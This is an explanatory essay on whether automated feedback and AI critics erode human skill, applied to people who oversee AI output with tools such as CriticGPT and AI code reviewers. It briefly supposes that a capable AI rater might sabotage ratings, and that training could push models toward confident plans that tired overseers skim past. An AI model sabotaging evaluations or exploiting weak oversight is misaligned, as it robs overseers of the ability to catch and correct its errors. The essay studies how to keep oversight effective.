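# Does relying on automated feedback weaken human skill, and does the same hold for people who oversee AI with the help of AI critics?

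## What automated feedback, AI critics and human oversight are

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems produce or do, and can reject or correct it. Many of them now use a second AI system, called an AI critic, to help them check. Automated feedback is machine-generated information on a person's own work, and it has a longer history. Spelling checkers underline words, for example, and autograders run students' programs against a set of tests. Learners often do better while they have such feedback, and sometimes do worse once it is gone. It is not yet known whether the same happens to people who oversee AI with the help of AI critics. The question is hard to answer partly because researchers use the same terms for several kinds of harm.

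Code review is a clear example of a person overseeing AI with the help of an AI critic. An AI agent writes a change to a company's software and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that a programmer must approve before the change goes in. Before she opens it, a second AI system reads the code and lists suspected bugs. The AI company Anthropic announced a tool of this kind in March 2026, in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) names others in industrial use, such as CodeRabbit and GitHub Copilot code review. In Anthropic's tool, several agents search the change in parallel, try to filter out false alarms, rank the remaining bugs by severity, and post a summary with comments beside the relevant lines. The tool leaves approval to a person. In Anthropic's example, it marked a routine-looking one-line change as critical because the change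 would have broken the service's login checks. The engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem alone.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That could mean that the findings are nearly always right or that engineers rarely dispute them. The figure also excludes bugs that the tool missed. On changes of under 50 lines, the tool finds something only 31% of the time, so for most small changes the programmer gets no findings and has to decide how hard to look for bugs herself.

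The programmer is an overseer, a person who judges AI output and can reject or correct it. So are a rater who scores chatbot answers and a clinician who decides whether to act on a program's reading of a scan. The bug-listing tool is an AI critic, a system that points out possible flaws in work that a human must judge. That work usually comes from another AI, whereas an autograder comments on what the student wrote. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe oversight as monitoring, validating, intervening in or overriding an automated system. By their summary, the EU's AI Act also expects overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to trust the machine too much. Actual oversight can fall short of this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which many AI-written pull requests got no review, and the humans who did take part often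 steered the agent instead of reading its code independently.

AI developers need human judgements during training, long before programmers use the product. A standard way to train a chatbot is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the chatbot's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters consistently miss a certain kind of error, the training can reward it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, point out that the method works because judging an answer is usually easier than producing a good one. They expect that as models improve, even experts will eventually be unable to tell reliably whether an output is correct.

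Their response at OpenAI was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques of code. It was meant to help contractors with a median of five years of Python experience. These contractors took about fifty minutes to review a piece of code and still caught fewer planted bugs than the model did. To test the two together, the researchers pre-filled the contractor's form with CriticGPT's comments. The contractor now kept, deleted, reworded or added comments, and adding was less common than keeping or deleting. Some deletion was necessary because CriticGPT also described bugs that did not exist.

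Researchers call this work scalable oversight, meaning methods that use AI to help people judge AI output they could not judge well alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that Google DeepMind prefers "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean getting through a larger number of outputs. Their AI rater was more accurate overall than a typical human rater at checking facts. They still argue for keeping human raters, because people and AI systems tend to fail on different cases, human values change and people have to be asked about them, and a capable AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings. Unaided skill, or how well a person does the task without machine help, matters most in the case of sabotage, since an overseer who suspects the helper cannot use it to check itself.

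### How much the machine gives away

Automated feedback and AI critics vary in how much of the thinking they leave to the person. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a user asked for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", so a file in a folder called "/safedir-old" would also pass. A machine could help a reviewer with this bug in five ways, ordered here from least to most revealing.

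| Help | What the reviewer gets | What the reviewer still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | A warning that the function has a security problem | Find the problem, explain it, fix it |
| Pointer | A highlight on the line with the path check | Work out what is wrong there, if anything |
| Evidence | A file in "/safedir-old" that the function opens | Work out why, and whether it matters |
| Reasoned verdict | A comment that the check is insecure because it compares text, not folders | Test the reasoning, fix the code |
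| Corrected answer | New code with a different check | Test the new code |

CriticGPT's actual comment quoted the check, called it insecure, gave two reasons (similarly named folders, and symlinks, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere) and recommended a different Python function, "commonpath". Those two or three sentences contained a pointer, a verdict and most of a correction, but no evidence in the form of a path the reviewer could try. Because "commonpath" does not follow symlinks, a reviewer who simply swapped it in would fix only the problem with similarly named folders and might believe that she had fixed both.

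Autograders mostly sit in the lower half of the scale. Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*, gave three groups of students different amounts of feedback. The first group saw only the tests and which of them failed, which is a signal. The second also saw the expected and actual outputs, which are evidence. The third got all of this plus hints, which come close to a correction. Feedback for learners can go further. Shute (2008), in *Focus on Formative Feedback*, lists types that include explanations of the correct answer and worked examples.

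During a colonoscopy, a polyp detector only points out tissue that might be a growth, by drawing a box around it on the video. The doctor decides what the tissue is. How much a chatbot does varies with the request. A student can ask for a hint or a finished essay, and pasting in a homework problem usually produces a full solution.

Most AI critics for code give a verdict with reasons, and they can often write a correction when asked. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a workflow in which a reviewer tags the AI on a comment, and the AI writes the fix and adds it to the pull request. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* describes another of the company's tools, which supports its verdicts with evidence by reproducing each bug before reporting it. Designers can choose where a critic falls on the scale. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant with separate outputs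 (search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, a judgement and a confidence score) and showed different raters different combinations.

The scale leaves out reliability. An autograder's tests normally come from a teacher who knows what the program should do, but an AI critic has no answer key, and it can raise false alarms or miss real flaws.

### Four effects that often share a name

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and cite deskilling, weaker critical thinking, reduced vigilance and over-reliance in support. All four effects may be real, but they affect different people over different lengths of time, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

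Two of the effects concern skill. Failure to acquire skill affects novices, who learn less because the aid does the work that would have taught them. Deskilling is losing an existing skill after using an aid. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call the first "upskilling inhibition" and the second "deskilling". Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls the first "never-skilling" and adds "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the machine's errors into later reasoning.

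Automation complacency means checking a machine less closely because it is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, reports it in experts as well as beginners and links it to situations in which several tasks compete for attention. Even a skilled programmer with forty pull requests to review by Friday is in that situation.

A person over-relies on a machine when she accepts its wrong advice and so makes a worse decision than she would have made without it. Over-reliance is a behaviour rather than a feeling, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses, so someone can distrust a tool and still over-rely on it. The related term automation bias covers both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, which is the risk for the programmer with the empty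 list.

These effects can lead to one another, though researchers disagree about which causes which. Natali and colleagues found papers that treat over-reliance as a cause of deskilling and others that treat it as a consequence. The effects can also occur separately, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben are equally skilled programmers who have both reviewed code with an AI critic for a year. An experimenter gave them comparable sets of changes to judge before and after that year.

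| Correct judgements | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 changes, no critic, before the year | 80 | 80 |
| 100 changes, no critic, after the year | 80 | 65 |
| 20 changes on which the critic errs, judged without it, after the year | 14 | 11 |
| 20 changes on which the critic errs, judged with it, after the year | 8 | 11 |

Ana over-relies on the critic but has lost no skill. She works as well as ever without it, but with its list in front of her she accepts mistakes she could have caught. Ben questions every comment and reads the code himself when the list is empty, so he does not over-rely. But for a year the critic has found most bugs before he could, and he has become worse at finding them. A different screen layout or a lighter workload might help Ana, while Ben needs practice.

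### The removal test and the wrong-advice test

A removal test measures skill after the aid is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without, and then tested all of them without AI, both immediately and a week later. The delayed test matters because learning, as Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, lasts and transfers to new tasks, while performance can depend on temporary support. A student who crams the night before a test can perform well without learning in this sense. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) measured unaided work only immediately after the AI task, so it describes gains that "carry over" and avoids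 the word "learning".

A removal test detects failure to acquire skill when it compares novices who used the aid with a group that never had it. Detecting deskilling requires people who already had the skill and some record of how good they were. The best-known attempt, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses, compared experienced doctors' unaided colonoscopies before and after their clinics introduced a polyp detector, though the patients in the two periods differed. Even a drop found in a fair comparison needs careful interpretation. Greengrass suggests that a clinician used to step-by-step prompts may keep working that way when the prompts stop, so a poor score could reflect habit more than lost knowledge. Once the aid is gone, there is no advice to follow or machine to check, so a removal test cannot detect over-reliance or complacency towards the aid, and Ana would pass it.

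A wrong-advice test keeps the aid in place and measures accuracy on the cases where it errs. For an AI critic, these cases should include both missed bugs and false alarms. The result depends heavily on the comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a traditional measure that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even when the person would have been wrong anyway. A stricter measure is how often people who had the right answer before seeing the wrong advice kept it. Jain and colleagues instead compared assisted and unassisted raters on the same kind of cases, which fits the definition of over-reliance used here.

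Suppose that a year ago Ben, like Ana, would have judged 14 of the 20 difficult changes correctly unaided. He now judges 11 correctly, with or without the critic. An experimenter who compares his score with the critic to his old score will diagnose over-reliance, even though the critic is not misleading him. Comparing it to his current unaided score avoids that mistake but hides his loss of skill. A wrong-advice test therefore needs an up-to-date baseline to detect over-reliance, and with that baseline it cannot detect deskilling. It detects complacency only indirectly, through the errors that people miss. To tell whether Ana never looked, or looked and deferred to the critic, the experimenter would also need a record of what she opened and for how long.

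Studies that measure learning mostly use the removal test, but many studies of learners don't measure it. Yan and colleagues criticise a meta-analysis of 69 studies for reporting a large gain in "academic performance" that probably reflects success on the immediate task. The evidence has improved since, but in a November 2026 review of 52 causal studies of generative AI in education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford still ask for more measurement after students lose access. Studies of overseers mostly use the wrong-advice test. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used lay participants or crowd workers, and that researchers have rarely followed how reliance develops over time. A crowd worker who is new to a task has hardly any skill to lose, and an hour is too short to lose it. Learner studies have the opposite gap, because a student's exam score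 without the chatbot does not show whether she would have noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

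## Three positions on whether the findings carry over to overseers

Studies of learners and studies of overseers mostly measure different things, so deciding whether the findings about learners apply to overseers depends partly on argument. Three arguments are common. The practice argument is that checking AI takes skill, skill comes from practice, and AI now does the work that provided the practice. People who compare AI to the calculator reply that losing a skill does little harm once a machine reliably does the job. Others think the outcome depends on what the machine is designed to show people and when.

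### The practice argument

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. At some point she may lose her feel for what a contract has strategically left out, because that feel came from drafting hundreds of them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, have the same worry about programmers, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to anyone who supervises AI agents. Combined, their reasoning goes like this:

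1. An overseer can catch an error only if she knows the work well enough to recognise it.
2. People acquire that knowledge by doing the work, and they need continued practice to keep it.
3. AI now does much of the work that used to give them practice.
4. So experienced overseers get worse at catching errors, and newcomers never become good at it.
5. As AI improves, people hand over more of the work while the standard an overseer has to meet goes up, so the gap widens.

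Shen and Tamkin are the most specific about what an overseer needs to know. Debugging skill lets her notice that AI-written code is wrong and work out why. Code reading lets her check the code before anyone deploys it, and understanding the underlying concepts lets her judge whether the code uses a library as its designers intended. They expect low-level code writing, such as remembering syntax, to matter less. In their trial, programmers who learned a new library with AI did worse on a later quiz without it. The quiz tested debugging, code reading and concepts, but not code writing, so the result is more relevant to oversight than a drop in students' essay marks would be.

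Some people who work this way report losing practice. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand involves reading a lot of irrelevant code and documentation, which teaches you how the whole system works, whereas Claude, the company's AI model, goes straight to the problem. Another worried less about losing skills in general than about losing the ability to supervise Claude safely, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". These are the impressions of employees who did not answer anonymously, and some of their colleagues disagreed.

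Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. They add a risk that Bainbridge's operators did not face, because their machines did not learn from human feedback. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads fluently, and developers count that approval as a success, training pushes the system towards confident, easily skimmed plans, which give the next overseer even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. If it occurs, one overseer's lapses could affect everyone who uses the model.

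They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step in a long plan that is already running. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but a weaker reason to think that supervising them erodes skill, since a demanding job can also keep people in practice.

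The lawyer in the example no longer gets practice at drafting, but she still reviews contracts all day. An AI critic would take over part of the reviewing too. Most of this literature is about AI that does the original work, and critics may weaken a reviewer's skill more.

### The calculator comparison

Nobody seems to have argued in print that AI critics in particular are safe for their users' skills. The fullest version of the argument is about students. After the University of Chicago announced in June 2026 that it would give all its students access to Claude, Carlo Ludovico Cordasco responded to the general alarm in *No, AI won't deskill students*. He writes that hardly anyone can still do long division on paper with confidence, and that we lost nothing we still had a use for.

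He then poses a dilemma about any task a student might hand to AI. If the AI does it badly, a student who cannot catch the mistakes will get poor marks, and so has a reason to learn. If the AI does it well, she no longer needs the skill. With some help from other authors, one can build a case about overseers from the same materials:

1. The purpose of oversight is to reach correct verdicts, and unaided skill matters only as a means to that.
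2. The critic normally stays available, so a test that takes it away measures a situation that rarely comes up at work.
3. Judging work is a different skill from producing it, and people can learn to judge without producing.
4. Many overseers are already experts, so findings about novices do not apply to them.
5. Feedback can teach, so an overseer may even improve by working with a critic.

If all this is right, a student's poor exam result after months of using a chatbot is weak evidence about whether a code reviewer who uses an AI critic will approve bad code.

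The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah partly supports relying on outside help in an essay excerpted in *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025). Appiah argues that human capability lies partly in networks. Nobody alone knows how to make a pencil, which takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, and we do not usually count this as a failing. Some of Anthropic's engineers take a similar view of their own work. One admitted to losing skills but said those skills could come back if needed. Another objected to the phrase "getting rusty" because it assumes programming will one day return to how it was before capable AI.

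Cordasco points out that a good editor can say exactly what is wrong with a novel she could never have written. Producing work is one way to learn to judge it, because writing a proof, for example, forces a student to weigh each step. A student can also learn by judging proofs, as long as something makes her judge them and corrects her when she judges badly.

Some evidence also supports the claim that many overseers are already experts. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), organisations typically give the role to specialists in the field or to people trained to detect AI failures. That description fits clinicians and code reviewers better than the crowd workers who take part in most experiments. On feedback that teaches, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Coach not crutch* that people who practised cover letters with an AI rewriting tool wrote better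 letters without it a day later than people who had practised alone. They think the tool taught by example. However, participants were learning to write and did not have to find flaws in the tool's writing.

The comparison with calculators is the weakest part of the case. Kotsko, in *Spare Capacity*, thinks we did lose something, because people with little feel for numbers have no "gut check" when they type in the wrong figure. More importantly, calculators hardly ever get a division wrong, whereas companies pay people to oversee AI because it makes mistakes. If AI wrote code as reliably as a calculator divides, a company could do without both the reviewer and the critic. For the comparison to work, the AI and its critic would together have to be that reliable, and somebody would need enough skill to confirm it.

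Cordasco's dilemma also depends on a teacher. A student who hands in the AI's mistakes gets a bad mark, but an overseer is in the teacher's position, and a bug she lets through may not surface for months. Cordasco describes a similar problem among students, some of whom find out too late that they needed a skill, and he blames courses that let empty work pass. A company that never tests its reviewers is like such a course. As an exception, he wants a few surgeons and pilots to keep their skills for emergencies in which the machine fails and nobody has time to relearn the job. An overseer who must take over when a critic fails surely needs to keep her skills for the same reason.

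Cordasco's distinction between judging and producing is more convincing, and it answers the worry about the lawyer, who could keep her skills by reviewing contracts. But a critic that lists the flaws before she has read the contract does not require her to judge it herself. A critic that showed her what she had missed only after she had made her own list would do both of the things Cordasco asks for.

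### The design argument

A critic could work either way, so perhaps no single answer applies to all of them. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, accept that people need practice to gain and keep a skill, and expect that handing a task over completely will weaken it. They add that a student can also ask AI for an explanation or for a hint about how to begin, with probably quite different results. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) singles out when a model steps in, how much it reveals, and whether its feedback supports a person's reasoning or replaces it. The argument can be put as follows:

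1. Some kinds of machine help leave people more of the thinking than others do.
2. People learn most from problems that are hard for them but within reach.
3. Help therefore harms learning mainly when it replaces their thinking on those problems.
4. Help misleads people mainly when it gives them a conclusion that they can adopt without checking.
5. So findings about learners carry over to overseers whose critics hand them conclusions that they could have reached alone, and much less to other overseers.

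The claims about learning draw on a trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani. Chess students who could ask for the best move at any time improved by 30% over twelve weeks, compared with 64% for students who got only automatic tips. In INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, Poulidis explains that the damage came from requests for help on positions that were challenging but feasible. Requests on trivial or hopeless positions made little difference. By the same logic, a critic's comment on a typo, or on a flaw far beyond a code reviewer's understanding, would do almost no harm to her skill. The harmful comments would be about bugs she could have found with another ten minutes of reading.

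Poulidis recommends alerting people to important decisions without telling them what to do. He also doubts that users can ration their own help, since the students knew the button was bad for them but pressed it more as the weeks went by. Bastani's suggestions in Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* include delaying hints by perhaps thirty seconds or capping requests per session.

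The claim about misleading people comes from Jain and colleagues. Their raters judged facts better when the assistant showed only search results and quoted evidence, but tended to follow its mistakes when it added a verdict with reasons or a confidence score. Once raters were more practised, the evidence stopped helping and the fullest version of the assistant made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers will have to keep adapting the help to the rater's skill, and suggest building assistants that teach.

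Both groups favour showing people less, but for different reasons. Poulidis and his co-authors wanted students to play better once the help was gone, whereas Jain and colleagues wanted raters to judge better while they had help. A display could achieve one without the other. For instance, an assistant that shows quoted evidence leaves the verdict to the rater but does the searching, which is a large part of a fact-checker's skill. A display can also hold back too much, since raters who saw search results without the selected quotations did no better than raters with no help.

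### Where the arguments part

The disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. **Does feedback harm learning, or only answers?** The practice argument relies heavily on studies in which AI could do the whole task. Cash and colleagues describe a mathematics experiment in which students with a tool that gave solutions later did worse than students who had no AI, while students with a tutor that withheld the answers did not. Feedback is not always harmless, however. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, used data on 52,000 online chess players and found that AI feedback on failures raised later performance, while feedback on successes lowered it. AI critics for code fall somewhere in between, because a comment that names the bug and recommends a fix is nearly an answer.

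2. **Are skilled people affected?** Supporters of the calculator comparison need the answer to be mostly no. Poulidis reports that advanced chess players over-used the help as much as beginners did, but those players were still learning, so this is not evidence that people lose skills they already have. Cash and colleagues list the effect of initial skill on later decay as an open question. The line between novices and experts is also less clear than it looks. More than half of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial had been coding for at least seven years, and they were still novices at the new library. A reviewer who faces unfamiliar code every month is often in their position.

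3. **Do overseers show the same effects?** Here the evidence is thin and points in more than one direction. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, warn that people who evaluate AI systems have biases that lead to systematic errors. They also reanalysed some earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the evaluators had probably succeeded partly because they knew things that the models did not. That supports the idea that an overseer's own knowledge matters, but the advantage shrinks as models improve, even if people lose no skill at all. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters, meanwhile, got better between the first and last rounds, from 75% to 83% accuracy. The practice argument would not lead one to expect this, although without a group that had never seen the assistant it is hard to say whether they would have improved faster alone.

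4. **Does lost skill matter if the critic stays?** Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give both sides something. In their economic model, a better automated checker leaves fewer errors for human skill to catch, so an organisation sensibly spends less on keeping its people in practice. In a numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works and 21.5% when it first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The numbers come from assumptions and not from a real workplace, but they show how a company could lower its expected costs and still be badly prepared for a failure. How much that matters depends on how often critics fail, how long the failure lasts, and whether anyone notices.

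5. **Can design prevent the harm?** Almost everyone here thinks that something can, but they would change different things. The World Economic Forum article and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to practise regularly without AI, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) similarly calls for investment in training and long-term upkeep of skills. Cordasco would reserve such training for a few people in critical jobs. Poulidis and Jain would change what the machine shows. The evidence for that last remedy has gaps: every student in the chess trial received alerts, so the trial cannot show that alerts are harmless, and Jain and colleagues did not test whether raters who had used the evidence display were any better or worse without it than raters who had always worked alone.

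## Do learners do worse when automated feedback is taken away?

Researchers have long asked whether feedback itself harms learning or only ready-made answers do. Psychologists who study movement were taking feedback away from learners decades before chatbots were in use. Researchers have since studied autograders, spelling checkers and chess programs, though not always by taking them away. In these studies, the learner attempts a task herself and a machine comments on her attempt. This is more like working with an AI critic than asking a chatbot for the answer is, and researchers have tested the latter in separate trials. The comparison is imperfect because a code reviewer usually did not write the code, but she still has to notice its errors, and psychologists expected constant feedback to weaken that ability.

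### The guidance hypothesis

In 1984, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis, that frequent feedback steers people towards good performance during practice but leaves them worse at the task once the feedback stops. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, Fujii, Lulic and Chen (2016) explain the reasoning by distinguishing two sources of feedback. Inherent feedback is what a learner sees and feels of her own movement. Augmented feedback is what a coach or machine adds, such as a score.

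If a blindfolded woman is learning to draw ten-centimetre lines and a machine announces her error after each one, she can do well just by making the next line shorter or longer, without ever learning what ten centimetres feels like. If the machine announces her error only after every other line, she has to judge the rest by the feel of her arm, and she can compare that feeling with what she heard after earlier lines. Constant feedback may also make her less steady. When she hears that she is two millimetres out, she changes a movement that was already as good as she could make it, and the next line may miss by more.

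The hypothesis therefore predicts a crossover, as in these invented figures:

| Average error | During practice | Next day, no feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback after every line | 4 mm | 12 mm |
| Feedback after every second line | 7 mm | 9 mm |

Learners who get constant feedback perform better during practice, but worse the next day, than learners who get it less often. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, call this a "reversal effect". Because results can reverse in this way, researchers on motor learning prefer delayed tests to practice scores.

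### Does the reversal happen?

The evidence that feedback frequency affects motor learning is weak, though textbooks present the effect as a basic principle. McKay and colleagues combined 75 comparisons from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test. The effect also did not change significantly between those points, which it would have to do to reverse. Results varied widely between studies, and nothing they examined explained the variation. The comparisons averaged only about 30 people each, and by their analysis the studies were "severely underpowered", meaning that most had too few participants to detect a real effect reliably.

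A second analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, had similar results. The analysis was preregistered. Most of the 74 eligible articles lacked the necessary data, so it included only 37 studies, with 1,145 people. Reduced feedback had an advantage of 0.06 standard deviations shortly after practice and 0.21 at a delayed test. The guidance hypothesis predicts an increase, but one this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47). The effect may be real but small, or it may exist only for some tasks, but neither analysis justifies treating it as an established principle.

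Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning in a Postural Control Task*, Marco-Ahulló, Villarrasa-Sapiña and colleagues (2024) asked 60 young adults to stand on a seesaw board and keep it level. During twelve thirty-second practice trials, a screen showed one group how far off balance they were on every trial, a second group on two trials in three, a third group on one in three, and a fourth group on none. Everyone was tested without the screen before practice, just after it and a day later. Only the group that had feedback on two trials in three improved significantly and kept the improvement. The group that had feedback on every trial did not improve, and got worse between the second and third tests.

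Marco-Ahulló and colleagues interpret this as support for the guidance hypothesis, but the evidence is weak. The groups' scores did not differ significantly at any of the tests. The group that got feedback on one trial in three did not improve significantly either, although it had more trials on which to practise relying on their own sense of balance. The researchers also chose the number of participants by assuming a very large effect (1.3 standard deviations), so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of more typical size.

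Fujii and colleagues got the opposite result. Twenty people wearing eye masks learned to reach for a target with an unfamiliar arm movement, similar to a hook punch. A tone grew louder the further their joints strayed from the intended pattern. Half of them heard the tone on all 100 practice trials, and the other half heard it on every second trial. People who had constant feedback were more accurate once the tone was gone, both immediately after practice and the next day. The researchers had expected the group with less feedback to do better. The two groups were equally steady on those tests, so there was no sign that people had learned to over-correct from constant feedback.

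This experiment had ten people in each group, so it is no more conclusive than the seesaw experiment. Their results may differ because they used different types of feedback. Marco-Ahulló and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which people seemed to depend more on feedback they saw than on feedback they heard. Another possibility is that feedback displaces a person's own error detection only if she can already detect errors. People who can't see their arm and have never made the movement before may have little idea when they are getting it wrong. If so, constant feedback would do more harm to a reviewer who could find the bugs herself than to one who would not have known where to look. The movement experiments do not test this directly.

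### Sorting images

An experiment in Belgium was closer to an overseer's work, because participants had to make judgements about what they saw. Vandist, Storms and Van den Bussche (2018), in *Semisupervised category learning facilitates the development of automaticity*, trained people to sort images into two complex categories. According to VUB, the Brussels university where Vandist did part of the research, 34 people took part over five days. For the first two days, they were told after every image whether they had sorted it correctly. Those who had become good at the task continued. On the next two days, half of them still got feedback on every image, while the others got it on a quarter of the images. On the last day, everyone had to sort as quickly as possible without feedback.

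The people who had received occasional feedback were faster and equally accurate. The others may have learned just as much but been thrown by the sudden loss of feedback. To check this, Vandist ran a second experiment with 38 people, half of whom got feedback on 95% of images and half on 5%. The design allowed comparison with the first experiment, and people given occasional feedback were still faster. But those who got feedback on only 5% of images made more mistakes, so feedback can be cut too far. Vandist concludes that learners need plenty of feedback at first and do better with less once they are competent. She doesn't know why, but people who are always told the answer may pay less attention, or people who are seldom told may work harder to keep up their own standards.

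The harm after feedback was removed was fairly mild. People who had received constant feedback were slower but no less accurate. The slowdown might not matter to a code reviewer with plenty of time, but it could to one with a long queue. The procedure also favoured learning, because participants always made their own judgement before they heard whether it was right, unlike a reviewer who opens the critic's list first.

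### Autograders

Students can usually submit code to an autograder many times before a deadline, and some rely on it instead of checking their own work. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* (Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues, 2021) describes this behaviour in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Students were supposed to write their own tests, run them, fix the problems and then submit. Many instead changed something, submitted it and waited to see whether their score went up. The teachers thought students were "learning the grader, not learning the concepts". Students' own tests often lagged behind their scores, which suggests that they wrote the tests afterwards to satisfy the marking scheme. In autumn 2019, 46% of the pairs working on the project saw their grade drop at least once between consecutive submissions.

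Baniassad and colleagues call this over-reliance. It differs from over-reliance on wrong advice, because the autograder's verdicts were presumably right. The teachers worried that students were not learning to check their own work. This is close to the worry behind the guidance hypothesis, since programmers use their own tests to detect errors without help.

For the next term, the teachers introduced a penalty. Whenever a pair's grade fell, the pair permanently lost half the difference, so a pair that dropped from 89 to 87 lost one point. The teachers forgave each pair's worst drop. They also asked students to think of each submission as a release to a client, who would not want a version that worked worse than the last.

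Submissions per pair fell from an average of 9.0 to 4.6, and only 6.5% of pairs now had a falling grade. About a third of survey respondents wrote that they had tested their own code more, and one reported double- and triple-checking code for the first time in a school assignment. But about a fifth mentioned stress, and twelve teams stopped at 90 to 95% rather than risk a penalty by trying for a perfect score. Another team missed the deadline because it waited too long to submit.

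The effect on learning is less clear. The median grade hardly moved, from 97% to 96%, but the mean fell from 92% to 82%. Baniassad and colleagues conjecture that the earlier grades were inflated and the later ones more accurate. Weaker students may also have been learning from the extra attempts, or caution alone may have lowered their scores. The study compared two terms without assigning students at random, and besides adding the penalty, the teachers removed a twelve-hour wait between grade checks, stopped giving marks for test coverage and provided some basic tests. Even the drop in submissions is ambiguous, because the autumn figure includes code that students may have uploaded only to share it with their partner.

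*Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (Zhang, Burte and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about autograders. It followed 199 students in an introductory Python course at five American community colleges. The autograder put its comments on a separate web page for each submission, so the researchers could see who had opened them. Students never opened 28% of these pages. When they looked at the comments on an imperfect submission, their next attempt scored higher 38.5% of the time, compared with 33.8% when they did not look.

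A gap of less than five percentage points is small, given that the comments addressed exactly the work the student was trying to fix. Some of the gap may also reflect diligence, because students who read comments may try harder in other ways. Zhang and colleagues found that the time students spent on a project predicted their score slightly better than the number of times they checked feedback. A higher score on the same task, with the autograder still running, shows improved performance but not necessarily learning.

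There is reasonable evidence that students leave checking their work to autograders, and that teachers can discourage this. But neither study measured unaided skill, so neither can show whether those students later find fewer bugs on their own. Baniassad and colleagues could not even compare the quality of the tests students wrote in the two terms, because many students did not hand in their tests once the tests no longer earned marks.

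### Spelling checkers, and who is most affected

One experiment did test people without the tool. In *Differences in Individual Metacognitive Awareness Make Cognitive Offloading Tools a Double-Edged Sword* (Wei and Nishimoto, 2026), 88 people listened to recordings and typed 50 missing words. They could then click on words they had misspelled to see the corrections, and afterwards they took the same test again. Wei and Nishimoto grouped participants by whether they used spelling checkers in everyday life and by "awareness", measured as the share of their own errors that participants detected and corrected.

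Among people with low awareness, everyday users of spelling checkers made an average of 7.74 errors on the second test, while non-users made 1.70. Among people with high awareness, using spelling checkers made little difference. If that is right, a tool does the most harm to people who don't examine their own mistakes, who may also be the least likely to notice that their skill has declined.

Wei and Nishimoto's experiment is a removal test, but it can't show that spelling checkers made anyone a worse speller. The researchers did not assign anyone to use a checker or go without one, and poor spellers have more reason to use one. The difference between the high- and low-awareness groups was only just statistically significant (p = 0.050). The awareness measure also seems to overlap with the outcome, because a person who does not correct her errors gets a low awareness score and probably makes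 more errors on the second test. The second test repeated words that participants had just had a chance to review, so it partly measured how well they used the corrections.

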